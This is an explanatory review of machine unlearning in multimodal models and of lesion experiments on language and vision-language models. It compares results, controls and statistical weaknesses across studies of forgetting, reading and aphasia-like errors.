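The comparison scores are also uncertain. After MMUnlearner, Qwen2-VL's picture accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember is 56.0% in MMUnlearner's own results, 52.6% in the distillation paper and 47.4% in the null-space paper. The other five scores for that model agree across the three papers to within 0.1 points, so a new training run is unlikely to explain the difference. The original model scored 56.0%, so MMUnlearner lowered accuracy by 0, 3.4 or 8.6 points, depending on which paper is right.

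### One request after another

Deletion requests arrive over time, and small losses from each can add up. *MLUBench* tests this with 127 real subjects, from dogs and planets to films and celebrities, divided into four successive requests. In the first, the model must forget 15 animals and five solar system bodies but keep 12 plants. All of its questions come with pictures.

A language model grades the answers. For subjects to forget, only a clear and sensible refusal earns full marks, while correct answers, wrong answers and gibberish all earn nothing. For subjects to keep, correct answers earn full marks. These are LLaVA-1.6-7B's scores on the subjects of the first request, as percentages of the maximum:

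| Method and subjects | After request 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, forget | 38.0 | 19.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent, keep | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal training, forget | 56 | 59 | 69 | 70 |
| Refusal training, keep | 51 | 45 | 37 | 27 |

The falling forget score under gradient ascent is unlikely to mean that knowledge returned, because the plant scores show that the model had stopped answering almost everything. In one example with gradient difference, LLaVA named a film's director correctly, then avoided the question in a coherent sentence after one request, and produced repetitive nonsense after three more rounds. With refusal training, by contrast, the model kept refusing properly, but it increasingly refused questions about plants as well.

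Most of the damage that *MLUBench* describes as cumulative came with the first request. The original model scores about 93% on the questions about the plants, so gradient ascent had already removed about 81 points by then. The build-up is clearer in the larger LLaVA-1.6-13B with KL minimisation, where the same score fell from 53.8% after one request to 3.0% after two. Almost all of NPO's scores fell to zero after the second request, which is surprising for a method designed to slow this kind of collapse, but its learning rate was at least 12 times that of the other methods.

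The loss extended to text. With gradient difference, LLaVA-1.6-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a text-only benchmark about common misconceptions, fell from 0.528 after the first unlearning request to 0.155 after the second and 0.005 after the third. A score so close to zero suggests that the model had lost fluency as well as knowledge.

*MLUBench* also trained the backbone and the visual parts separately. With KL minimisation, the score for the plants was 18.4% after one request and 0% after four when only the backbone changed, and 48.4% and 13.8% when only the visual parts changed. The paper concludes that unlearning in either part breaks the alignment between vision and language. Damaged vision would also lower the scores after four requests, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations without text-only versions of the questions.

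*MLUBench* provides more direct evidence by measuring the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector in Qwen3-VL-4B. This distance grew by 5% to 9% after unlearning. That is weak evidence that the link between images and text is broken, since the distance also grows if all the vectors become longer, and it doesn't show whether a picture of a rose still leads to the word "rose".

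Some methods avoid collapse under repeated unlearning requests. Wang and colleagues split the MLLMU-Bench forget set into five requests and found that, with their null-space method, accuracy on the people to keep declined slowly. *MLUBench* proposes LUMoE, which leaves the original weights unchanged. A second model identifies the subject of each question, and if that subject is on the list to forget, LUMoE loads a LoRA adapter trained to refuse. Scores stayed at 95% or more for subjects to forget and 88% or more for subjects to keep. However, the original model still contains all the information, and the system has to keep a list of the forgotten subjects.

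### Damage inside the reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can reveal a fact there even if its final answer is wrong. To measure this, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) added written reasoning to MLLMU-Bench in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They searched the reasoning for the exact fact, asked a language model whether the reasoning implied it, and averaged the rates of exact and implied leaks. If the model should have forgotten that someone lives in Japan, "He lives in Tokyo" counts as an implied leak.

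For people the model is meant to remember, the same measure should be read the opposite way, because the model should still use what it knows about them. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after it unlearned 5% of the people. R²MU is a method for text-only reasoning models that disturbs the internal vectors the model produces while reasoning. R-MUSE is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Forget: accuracy | Forget: fact in reasoning | Keep: accuracy | Keep: fact in reasoning |
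|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 51.7% | 78.5% | 46.1% | 81.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.4% | 68.2% | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| MMUnlearner | 46.8% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 68.3% |
| R²MU | 47.2% | 51.2% | 42.5% | 68.0% |
| R-MUSE | 20.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% | 80.1% |

MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on the people the model was meant to remember by only 3.1 points, but facts about them appeared in its reasoning 12.9 points less often. A test of final answers would miss most of that change. The change may be harmless if the model merely writes less, so Li and colleagues also had a language model judge three times whether each line of reasoning was valid and supported by the evidence. All the training-based methods lowered this score. R²MU lowered it severely, and its models often repeated "wait" or "thinking" without making progress.

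R-MUSE doesn't change the model's weights. While the model is answering, it shifts the internal vectors towards those of a refusal, after removing the part of the shift that overlaps with directions linked to step-by-step reasoning. A gate prevents the shift from being applied to unrelated questions. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on questions about people the model was supposed to remember fell from 54.1% to 34.0% without the gate and the overlap correction, but only to 54.0% with the full method. The results table pools questions with and without pictures, so it doesn't show whether reasoning suffered more in one modality.

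Gradient ascent did much less harm here than in *MLUBench*. According to the *Supplemental Material of Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the researchers stopped it early, once the model's perplexity on the retain set rose too high. The models and questions also differ, but the stopping point probably explains part of the gap. It is hard to compare collateral damage between studies without knowing how long the training ran in each.

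### What was the model supposed to forget?

Researchers disagree about which of these losses count as damage. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* treats uneven forgetting across text and images as a failure, but MMUnlearner and the two methods from Wang and colleagues are designed to produce it.

In their distillation paper, Wang and colleagues defend the narrower goal as more flexible, because a developer who wants both kinds of knowledge gone can first remove the link from the face and then apply ordinary text unlearning. This is reasonable in principle, but the combination would need its own test for collateral damage, since *MLUBench* shows how badly a second round of unlearning can go.

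The goals call for different results on the same questions:

| Goal | Fact, from a picture | Fact, from the name | "Who is this?" | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the link from the face | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Remove one fact everywhere | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Remove the person altogether | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On UMU-Bench, the null-space method left text accuracy on the people the model was meant to forget at 82.0%, which fully meets the first goal and completely fails the other two. Gradient ascent lowered it to 58.0%, which counts as collateral damage under the first goal and partial success under the other two.

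Researchers also disagree about which answers count as forgetting. MMUnlearner counts any wrong answer, so its model passed the test when it called an architect a marine biologist. *MLUBench* would give no credit for that answer. A confident false statement about a real person may be worse than the true one, so a privacy team would have good reason to prefer *MLUBench*'s stricter rule.

Before training starts, a tester can write down in a few lines what the model should forget and what it should keep. If the model is meant to unlearn Taylor Swift's birthplace, the target might be that it declines to say where she was born, whether the question gives her name or her photograph, still names her when shown the photograph, and loses at most two points in either modality on questions about other singers.

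## What do lesion experiments show about verbal and visual abilities?

Fine-tuning and unlearning can change weights throughout a model, so it is often hard to tell which part caused the loss of an ability. In a lesion experiment, researchers disable chosen units of a trained network, without further training, and see which abilities get worse. A unit is usually a neuron, one of the values that a layer computes for each token.

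A typical study has four steps:

1. Show the model two kinds of input, such as pictures of words and pictures of objects, and record how strongly each unit responds to each.
2. Rank the units by the difference and disable those at the top.
3. Test the ability that should suffer and at least one that should not.
4. Repeat with equal numbers of randomly chosen units from the same layers.

The first step shows only that a unit responds to something. The model may never use that response, so the researchers still have to disable the unit and see what happens.

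### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Researchers disable a neuron by replacing its value, or activation, with another one. For example, a hypothetical neuron's activation usually lies between 5 and 7 and averages 6. Its activation is 6.5 when the model reads "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and 5.5 when the model reads "The key on the table", which should continue with "is".

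| Ablation | Replacement value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6.5 becomes 0 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over many inputs | 6.5 becomes 6 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a similar input with a different answer | 6.5 becomes 5.5 |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but later layers normally never receive a 0 from this neuron. The model may fail because of the strange value, even if it did not need the neuron's information. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, prefer counterfactual ablation for this reason. But counterfactual ablation removes only what differs between the two inputs. If a neuron has the value 6 for every sentence and the model needs it for every sentence, counterfactual ablation leaves it at 6, so the test doesn't detect that the model needs the neuron.

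Han and colleagues applied the method to six text-only language models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much each neuron $i$ matters:

$$\text{importance}_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the original and the alternative input, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between the two inputs and the answer depends on that activation. They then disabled the 0.1% of neurons that scored highest for one task while the model did a different task.

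| Neurons disabled | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it makes up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. The unweighted average across the four domains is 19.1%. The contrast is still large. Language and formal reasoning come close to a double dissociation, since each lesion mostly harms its own domain.

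Mean and zero ablation gave similar results here, but they may differ more in larger lesions, which put many more unusual values into the network at once. These models take only text, so the experiment separates verbal abilities from one another but cannot compare them with visual abilities.

### A lesion that impairs reading

Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, used a much larger lesion on a VLM, Qwen2-VL-72B. They wanted to imitate dyslexia, which researchers have linked to low activity in a brain area that responds to written words. They showed the model images of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and gave each unit a score:

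$$t = \frac{m_{\text{word}} - m_{\text{other}}}{\text{SE}}.$$

The numerator is the unit's average response to words minus its average response to the other three kinds of image, and SE is the standard error of that difference. A unit that averages 3 for words and 1 for the rest, with a standard error of 0.4, scores 5. If its responses varied more and the standard error were 2, it would score 1.

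In the reading test, the model must classify an image of a string of letters as a real word, such as "basket", or an invented one, such as "cigbert". Honarmand and colleagues set the highest-scoring units to zero and enlarged this lesion until accuracy on 400 strings fell below 65%. That threshold is one standard deviation below the human average, and guessing would score 50%. The lesion then covered 6.89% of the units in the backbone's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The final reading score came from 100 other strings.

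| Test | Word-selective units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word, shown as an image | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles (RAVEN) | No significant change | −21% |
| Choosing which of two pictures fits a typed sentence | +10% | −13% |

Reading stayed above the 65% threshold after the random lesions, which disabled the same number of units in the same layers. Two other VLMs, Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B, also read worse after a word-selective lesion, but their performance on the puzzles did not change significantly.

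The lesion had to be complete, because when Honarmand and colleagues only turned the units' activity down or up, the model either behaved almost normally or wrote nonsense. The lesion is therefore an imperfect imitation of dyslexia, in which the brain area is less active than usual but still works. The most word-selective units predicted activity in the human reading area better than random units did, but only in sets of up to about 1.25% of the units, far fewer than the lesion disabled.

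### How selective is the reading loss?

The evidence that visual reasoning survived comes from twelve puzzles, all from the easy section of the test. Even if the lesion had not changed any answers, the true loss on puzzles of this kind could be as large as 22 percentage points (the one-sided 95% limit). The study averages over 20 runs, but each run repeats the same puzzles with a slightly different set of disabled units, so the runs add no information about other puzzles. However, random lesions lowered the score on these puzzles, so the puzzles are hard enough to show some kinds of damage.

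Random lesions also damaged reading, two-thirds as much as the word-selective lesion did. The two kinds of lesion differed by 11 points on reading and by about 21 on the puzzles, so the word-selective lesion stands out mainly because it spared the puzzles, and only partly because it harmed reading more.

A unit can respond strongly to words without being specific to reading. Honarmand and colleagues also disabled word-selective units in the vision encoder, in the part that joins it to the backbone, and in the backbone's attention layers. In all three, puzzle scores fell faster than reading scores. They chose the MLP layers because only those gave the selective pattern. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it makes confirming the result on new puzzles more important.

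The main result is a single dissociation. It is stronger evidence than most single dissociations because random lesions harmed both tests about equally, which suggests that the puzzles are not more resistant to damage in general. A double dissociation would require a second lesion that harms performance on the puzzles but spares reading. Promising targets for that lesion include the attention layers and the units that respond most to faces or objects, which researchers could identify with the same set of images.

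The biggest gap in the evidence for a modality-specific loss is that the model never saw the test words as typed text. It may have lost the ability to read printed words, or it may no longer know which strings are English words. The disabled units are in the backbone, which also processes typed words. In several of its errors on printed words, the model copied the letters correctly ("hus", "creat" and "albust") but called the strings real words, which suggests that it could still read them. It also understood typed sentences well enough to pick the right picture, but that doesn't require telling real words from invented ones.

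The results with different fonts, however, suggest that at least part of the loss depends on how the letters look. The lesioned model did better when the words appeared in Comic Sans or in OpenDyslexic, a font designed for people with dyslexia, than in Arial, and it did worse in Papyrus. The intact model showed no significant differences between fonts. Typed text has no font, so typing the same 100 strings into both models would be an easy way to find out how much of the loss depends on the letters' appearance.

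Some of the "reading" errors were failures to answer. The model left one reply empty, wrote others in Chinese characters, and answered one question with "image of the image of the image". The 32% drop therefore reflects a loss of fluency as well as a loss of reading ability.

Honarmand and colleagues go further and describe the loss as a problem with the sounds of words, as in many people with dyslexia. Accuracy fell by 8% on items that sound like real words, such as "beaf", while the fall on items with swapped letters, such as "golve", was just short of statistical significance. These results are weak evidence that the two losses differ.

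### A handful of neurons can silence a model

Random lesions may harm every test because a few neurons matter for everything. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, searched for such neurons in two VLMs. They scored each neuron by

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j}\right|^{\alpha} |a_j|,$$

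where $a_j$ is its activation on image $j$, $M$ is the number of images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is here the training loss. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much the loss's sensitivity to the neuron counts. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they set $\alpha$ to 0, which leaves only the size of the activation.

They then disabled neurons from the top of the list while the model described photographs of ten kinds of object. Disabling five neurons in the MLP layers of LLaVA's backbone was enough to make the model end its answer without writing a word for every kind of object, and in one setting four were enough. For InstructBLIP, it took between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the kind of object. Lesions in the vision parts made the models worse at understanding pictures but did not stop them from writing.

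A model that writes nothing fails questions about pictures as well as questions in words, so this difference between the components, though real, isn't a selective loss of verbal ability. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish malformed text, which suggests a damaged ability to write, from fluent but wrong descriptions, which suggest damaged vision. For example, a model with damaged vision might describe a cat when the photograph shows a car.

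Their result also matters for the random control. LLaVA's backbone has 352,256 MLP neurons, and disabling a random 6.89% of them would have a 30% chance of hitting at least one of the critical five. Losing one may do far less harm than losing all five, and Qwen2-VL-72B may have no such neurons. If it does, the word-selective lesion could have spared the puzzles just because it missed those neurons. A fairer control would match the random units to the chosen ones on their usual activation, since activation alone was enough to find the critical neurons in LLaVA.

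### Naming pictures with a damaged language layer

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) lesioned LLaVA 1.6 with noise instead of ablation and compared it with 278 people whose strokes had caused aphasia, a loss of language. The model and the patients named the pictures in a standard 175-item test. The intact model named 158 correctly, so the researchers used only those items and scaled the counts up to 175.

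They left the vision encoder and projector intact and damaged one of the 40 backbone layers at a time. Each affected weight $w$ became

$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

with $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0. This is heavy damage, since even at 1.1 about 18% of the affected weights change sign. With 40 layers, ten noise levels and ten settings for the share of units affected, there were 4,000 configurations. Yang and colleagues ran each with 50 random seeds, or 200,000 runs in all. In an earlier comparison on 81 patients, noise had matched the patients' errors better than setting weights to zero did.

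The answers fall into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" is a formal error (a real word that sounds similar), "dragonfly" is a mixed error, "table" is an unrelated word and "flitterfly" is an invented word. The other two categories are correct answers and no response.

The kind of error depended on which layer received the noise. With noise in the first ten layers, the model mostly gave no answer. Noise in the middle and upper layers caused most of the semantic errors, and high noise in the last dozen or so layers caused most of the invented words. Average accuracy was 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last.

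None of this shows whether the damage was visual or verbal. To name a picture, a model has to see it, recognise the object, find the word and write it. When the damaged model called peas "corn", it may have mistaken the vegetable or recognised it and picked the wrong word. The intact encoder doesn't rule out visual damage, because the copying experiment of Cohen and colleagues suggested that the backbone does part of the recognition.

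Two more tests would help. One would ask for the word without a picture, for example "Which small green vegetables grow in pods?" The other would ask whether two photographs show the same kind of object, so that the model only has to answer yes or no. A model that fails the first and passes the second probably has a verbal problem, and the reverse would suggest a visual one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only naming, and cite a study of stroke patients in which a naming test alone missed about 37% of those with impaired repetition and comprehension.

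### What a search through 200,000 runs can prove

Yang and colleagues report that the damaged model matched 79.5% of the patients in all seven categories. For each patient, they chose the best of the 200,000 runs. The share falls steeply with less searching:

| How they chose the run | Matched in at least six categories | Matched in all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 200,000 runs | 97.8% | 79.5% |
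| Best of the 4,000 runs with one seed, averaged over seeds | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Each patient's best configuration, median over its 50 seeds | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five random runs | 34.9% | Not given |
| One random run | 13.4% | Not given |

For 117 of the 221 patients with a full match, the match depended on the random seed. Lesions with the same layer, share of units and noise level usually failed to reproduce it when the seed changed.

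The criterion for a match was also loose in some categories. A model's count matched a patient's if the difference was within two standard deviations of the variation in people's own scores between two sittings. For invented words, this allowed a difference of about 23 answers. The average patient produced 14 invented words, so a model that never invented a word would still match that patient in this category.

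A significance test in the paper compares the best of 200,000 runs with a single random one, so picking the best run could by itself explain much of the difference. In a fairer comparison that gave each side five tries, real runs matched 34.9% of the patients in at least six categories, and artificial error profiles built from the same statistics matched 25.8%. When a match required only five categories, the real runs had no advantage. The main text says the artificial profiles lack the correlations between error types, but the supplement says they keep them, so it is unclear what the nine-point advantage measures.

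A match is also weak evidence of where the damage is. Within the tolerance, one patient's profile matched both noise in 10% of the units of layer 10 and stronger noise in 30% of the units of layer 34. In a control, Yang and colleagues damaged only units that responded strongly during naming. This matched 36.7% of the patients in all seven categories on the median measure, compared with 37.4% when they damaged random units. So the choice of units hardly mattered here, unlike in the reading study. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similar errors do not imply similar mechanisms.

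Because the search was so broad, its failures are more informative than its matches. The model rarely replaced a word with a real word that sounds similar. Such errors made up at most 8.4% of its answers, with noise in the most susceptible layer, but averaged 38% in patients who mainly make them. Four of the six patients whom the search could not match in six categories mainly made these errors. The matches would be equally convincing if the researchers chose a configuration using half of the pictures and it predicted the patient's errors on the other half without further searching.

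### Visual neurons and text neurons

Researchers can also look for specialised neurons by their responses to tokens from each modality. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this for all 352,256 MLP neurons in the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran the model on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 samples that most activated each neuron.

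Activations are scaled from 0 to 10. A sample counts as visual if more than four image tokens exceed 2, and as text if more than two text tokens exceed 3. It is multimodal if both conditions hold and unknown if neither does. A neuron with 40 visual samples and 10 multimodal ones is visual with a probability of 0.8. Xu and colleagues found neurons of each kind. Many multimodal neurons respond to the same idea in images and text, such as the parts of a photograph that show doughnuts and the word "doughnuts".

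The labels depend on the cut-offs, which are fairly low for images. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 tokens, so a neuron that responds to fewer than 1% of them can still count as visual. Each sample also pairs the text with an image, so a "text neuron" may respond to a word partly because of information the model has already extracted from the image.

A visual neuron in this sense responds to image tokens, but answers about pictures may not depend on it. Sorting neurons this way would be a good first step in a lesion study. Researchers could disable the most clearly visual neurons in one copy of the model and the same number of text neurons in another, then ask both copies where Taylor Swift was born, once using her name and once using her photograph. If, across many such pairs of questions, the first copy failed only with photographs and the second only with names, that would be a double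 dissociation between the modalities themselves, which neither the reading study nor the naming study was designed to find.

### When two abilities share the same neurons

Verbal and visual abilities could be separate even if a lesion experiment failed to show it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that two functions can use the same neurons and still be independent, because each depends on a different combination of those neurons' activations.

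Suppose two neurons have the activations 3 and 1. Ability A depends on their sum, 4, and ability B on their difference, 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, which damages both abilities. Lesioning single neurons cannot remove only A, but changing the activations to 1 and −1 can, because the sum becomes 0 and the difference stays at 2.

In general, the method multiplies the vector of activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$, sets some of the resulting coordinates to zero with a mask $M$, and transforms the result back:

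$$h' = Q^{-1} M Q\, h.$$

If $Q$ only reorders the neurons, this is an ordinary lesion. Saha and colleagues also let $Q$ rotate the activations, or apply any invertible linear transformation within a limit on how much it distorts them. They trained $Q$ so that one group of coordinates was enough for each task, and tested the lesions on new data.

They applied this to recurrent networks trained on 11 simple tasks. Recurrent networks process their input step by step. In one task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another, it identifies the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives an index of double dissociation between these two tasks, where a higher value means a clearer separation. Softplus and tanh are functions for computing a neuron's activation from its input.

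| What the lesion removes | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, lesions of single neurons suggest that the two tasks are inseparable, but lesions of directions separate them fairly well. That separation may be partly an artifact of the direction method, which is more flexible and was trained to separate the tasks. Testing on new data reduces this risk, and lesions of random directions would be a useful further control.

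The evidence from larger models is less direct. Saha and colleagues report that content and style separate in vision models, as do grammar and meaning in language models. They judged this by retrieval, for example by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in the "content" directions show the same scene. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that a model without one of them would lose only one ability.

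Their claim that grammar and meaning share neurons can be consistent with the separation that Han and colleagues found between small sets of neurons, because the two studies divided abilities at different levels. Han and colleagues separated language as a whole, including grammar and word meaning, from three kinds of reasoning. Broad abilities may use mostly different neurons while finer ones share them. Neither study tested a model on the same question in words and in pictures, so it remains open whether lesioning single neurons can impair a model's recognition of a name but not a face, or the reverse.

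## How does a lesion differ from a weight edit?

Unlearning can make a model fail mainly on names or mainly on faces, as with Taylor Swift. It is a kind of weight edit in which developers use training data to compute new weight values. Researchers can lesion a part of a model to test whether the model needs that part for a task. A trained edit instead shows the effect of training on an objective, which often makes small changes in many places.

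| What a tester can observe | Lesion | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The researcher chooses it | Training determines it, within the parts left trainable |
| Weights changed | Often few, each by a large amount | Often millions, most by a small amount |
| Adjustment elsewhere | None | Trainable parts can adapt to one another |
| Undoing it | Switch the units back on, or copy back the old weights | Remove the LoRA matrices, or copy back the old weights |
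| Typical errors | Loops, empty answers, broken text | Refusals or wrong facts, and broken text if training goes too far |

The lesion that silenced LLaVA-1.5-7B disabled five MLP neurons. Each has about 12,300 weights, so the lesion removed roughly 61,000 of the model's 7 billion weights. LoRA trains relatively few parameters, but it can still change many weights, because the product of its two matrices generally alters every entry of the original matrix.

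The more important difference for interpretation is whether later layers can adjust. If one layer's outputs change during training, later trainable layers can learn to use the new values. After a lesion, the later layers receive altered values but still have their old weights. A lesion can therefore break an ability that the removed unit did not implement, and training can hide damage to one part of the model by changing another.

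### States the network never met in training

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, give this as the main caution about lesions. They worked with five text-only models of about 1 billion parameters. Each lesion affected one weight matrix $W$ in one layer, either in attention or in the MLP:

$$\widetilde W = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } s \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

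The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each weight by its own entry in $M$. At a severity $s$ of 0.25, about a quarter of the weights become zero. The lesioned models answered about 20 prompts, and another language model checked the answers for symptoms of aphasia.

After a lesion, as after zero ablation of single neurons, the model may fail because later layers receive values that never occurred in training, rather than because it needed what the lesion removed. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their results as a stress test of the model rather than a description of what each component normally does.

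They also replaced the weights with their average instead of zero and got similar results. This is weak reassurance because the weights in a trained matrix usually average close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same.

Repetition was the most common symptom, appearing in 43.4% of the models' outputs, against 10.9% of texts by people, most of whom had aphasia. Some of this repetition probably occurred because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. Damage to the MLP led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers than damage to attention did, but the difference was small, and a tester who saw only the errors would have little chance of identifying the damaged component.

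A lesion that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. But when Roll and colleagues zeroed a quarter of one MLP matrix in each of several layers at once, the damage caused loops in 41% of answers. The model may well use each of these layers and rely on the others when one is damaged.

### Using training to choose the lesion

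Some studies combine the two approaches, using training to find important units and then disabling them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, fine-tuned text-only models on the speech of people with aphasia. One version learned from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is effortful and ungrammatical. Another learned from people with Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. During this training, they gave each unit $u$ a score:

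$$\text{Score}(u) = \sum_{s}\sum_{\theta \in u} \left|g_\theta^{(s)}\,\theta^{(s)}\right|.$$

Here $\theta^{(s)}$ is a weight at training step $s$ and $g_\theta^{(s)}$ is its gradient. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.01 to the score. The score is high for units with large weights whose gradients stay large during training.

Wang and colleagues compared two models, OLMo and OLMoE. In OLMo, every unit takes part in processing every token. In OLMoE, each of the 16 layers has 64 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. They disabled between 0.5% and 2% of the units in each model; 2% is about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. To disable a unit, they either set its output to zero or overwrote its weights with random values, which leaves the unit active but makes its output meaningless.

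The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 on the text-based parts of a clinical aphasia test, which is scored from 0 to 100. Anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so they were barely above the threshold. Random lesions lowered the scores, and targeted lesions lowered them more. When asked "How are you today?", OLMo replied sensibly after a random lesion, but after a lesion to the Wernicke units it replied "You are not an AI model."

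This shows that the ranking found units the models depend on. It is weaker evidence that those units are related to a particular kind of aphasia. The score favours units that the model uses heavily for any text, and the random units match the targeted ones in number but not in how heavily the model uses them. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores, which is expected if both rankings mostly found generally important units, but in OLMoE the Wernicke lesion did more damage. A better control would rank units during fine-tuning on healthy speech and disable the same number.

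In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned VisualCLA, a Chinese vision-language model, on 43 healthy people's spoken descriptions of a drawing that clinicians use to test for aphasia. In each of 224 parts of its language model, they selected the 1% of weights whose gradients changed most. They then disrupted those weights and compared the model's descriptions of the drawing with those of 51 patients.

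Lesions in 16 parts gave output like Broca's aphasia, in 5 like Wernicke's, and in 3 like global aphasia, which affects nearly all language. Wang and Li seem to have damaged one part at a time. If so, Broca's aphasia would be the easiest to reproduce, since 16 different lesions each produced output like it. They conclude that it was the hardest, because it required damage to the most parts.

The lesions are in the language model, but every test used the drawing, so the results can't separate a verbal loss from a visual one. The researchers could also have the model retell a written account of the scene. If it did this well but described the drawing badly, the loss would be specific to pictures.

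### MANU: removing neurons that prefer one modality

Modality-aware neuron unlearning (MANU) uses a lesion to make a model forget. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, score the MLP neurons in both the vision encoder and the backbone. One of their four measures compares a neuron's average absolute activation on questions with pictures, $a_M$, with its average on text-only questions, $a_T$:

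$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|a_M - a_T|}{a_M + a_T}.$$

A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one with averages of 3 and 3 scores 0. Two other measures make the same kind of comparison, using how often the neuron is active and the squares of its activations. The fourth measures how much the neuron's activations vary. MANU adds up the four measures for the people to forget, divides by the same sum for the people to keep, and sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. It does no further training.

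This is an odd way to choose which neurons to remove to make a model forget someone in both modalities. A neuron that responds equally to the person's name and face would be an obvious candidate, but it scores zero on three of the four measures.

The main results average the text-only and picture questions. Here is LLaVA-1.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, with 10% of the invented people to forget:

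| Neurons removed | People to forget | People to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

The 2% lesion was fairly selective, lowering scores by 10.8 points on the people to forget and 1.8 on the people to keep. Enlarging it to 10% lowered scores by only another 3.6 points on the people to forget but another 10.7 on the people to keep, so the enlargement mostly caused general damage. Liu and colleagues compare MANU with four training methods and a prompt, but not with a random lesion of equal size.

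The MANU paper also plots the two modalities separately for LLaVA. It reports that MANU lowered performance on both, while gradient ascent and gradient difference lowered it mainly on questions with pictures. Another team reports quite different results for MANU.

### MIP-Editor: a lesion followed by training

Li, Li and colleagues argue in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* that scoring neurons one by one misses how they work together across layers. Their method, MIP-Editor, looks for one path of neurons through the backbone using text-only questions, and another through the vision encoder using questions with pictures.

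To find the text path, MIP-Editor scales the activations of the chosen neurons from zero to their normal values in equal steps. At each step, it measures how strongly the probability of the answer responds to small changes in those activations, and it adds up the results. Measuring only at the normal values could miss an important neuron, because small changes hardly affect the probability once the answer is nearly certain. MIP-Editor keeps the neuron with the highest total in one layer, then moves to the next layer. For the visual path, it uses squared gradients.

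It then sets the neurons on both paths to zero and retrains only those neurons. The training pushes the internal vectors for the people the model should forget towards a random direction, and keeps the vectors for everyone else close to their original values. So the location of the change is known, as in a lesion, but a training objective determines the final weights.

The next table gives results on MLLMU-Bench for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 5% of the people to forget. All the scores come from the MIP-Editor paper.

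| Change | Forget, picture | Forget, text | Keep, picture | Keep, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 49.6% | 37.7% | 47.2% |
| MANU | 36.0% | 30.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| MIP-Editor, visual path only | 32.0% | 49.6% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
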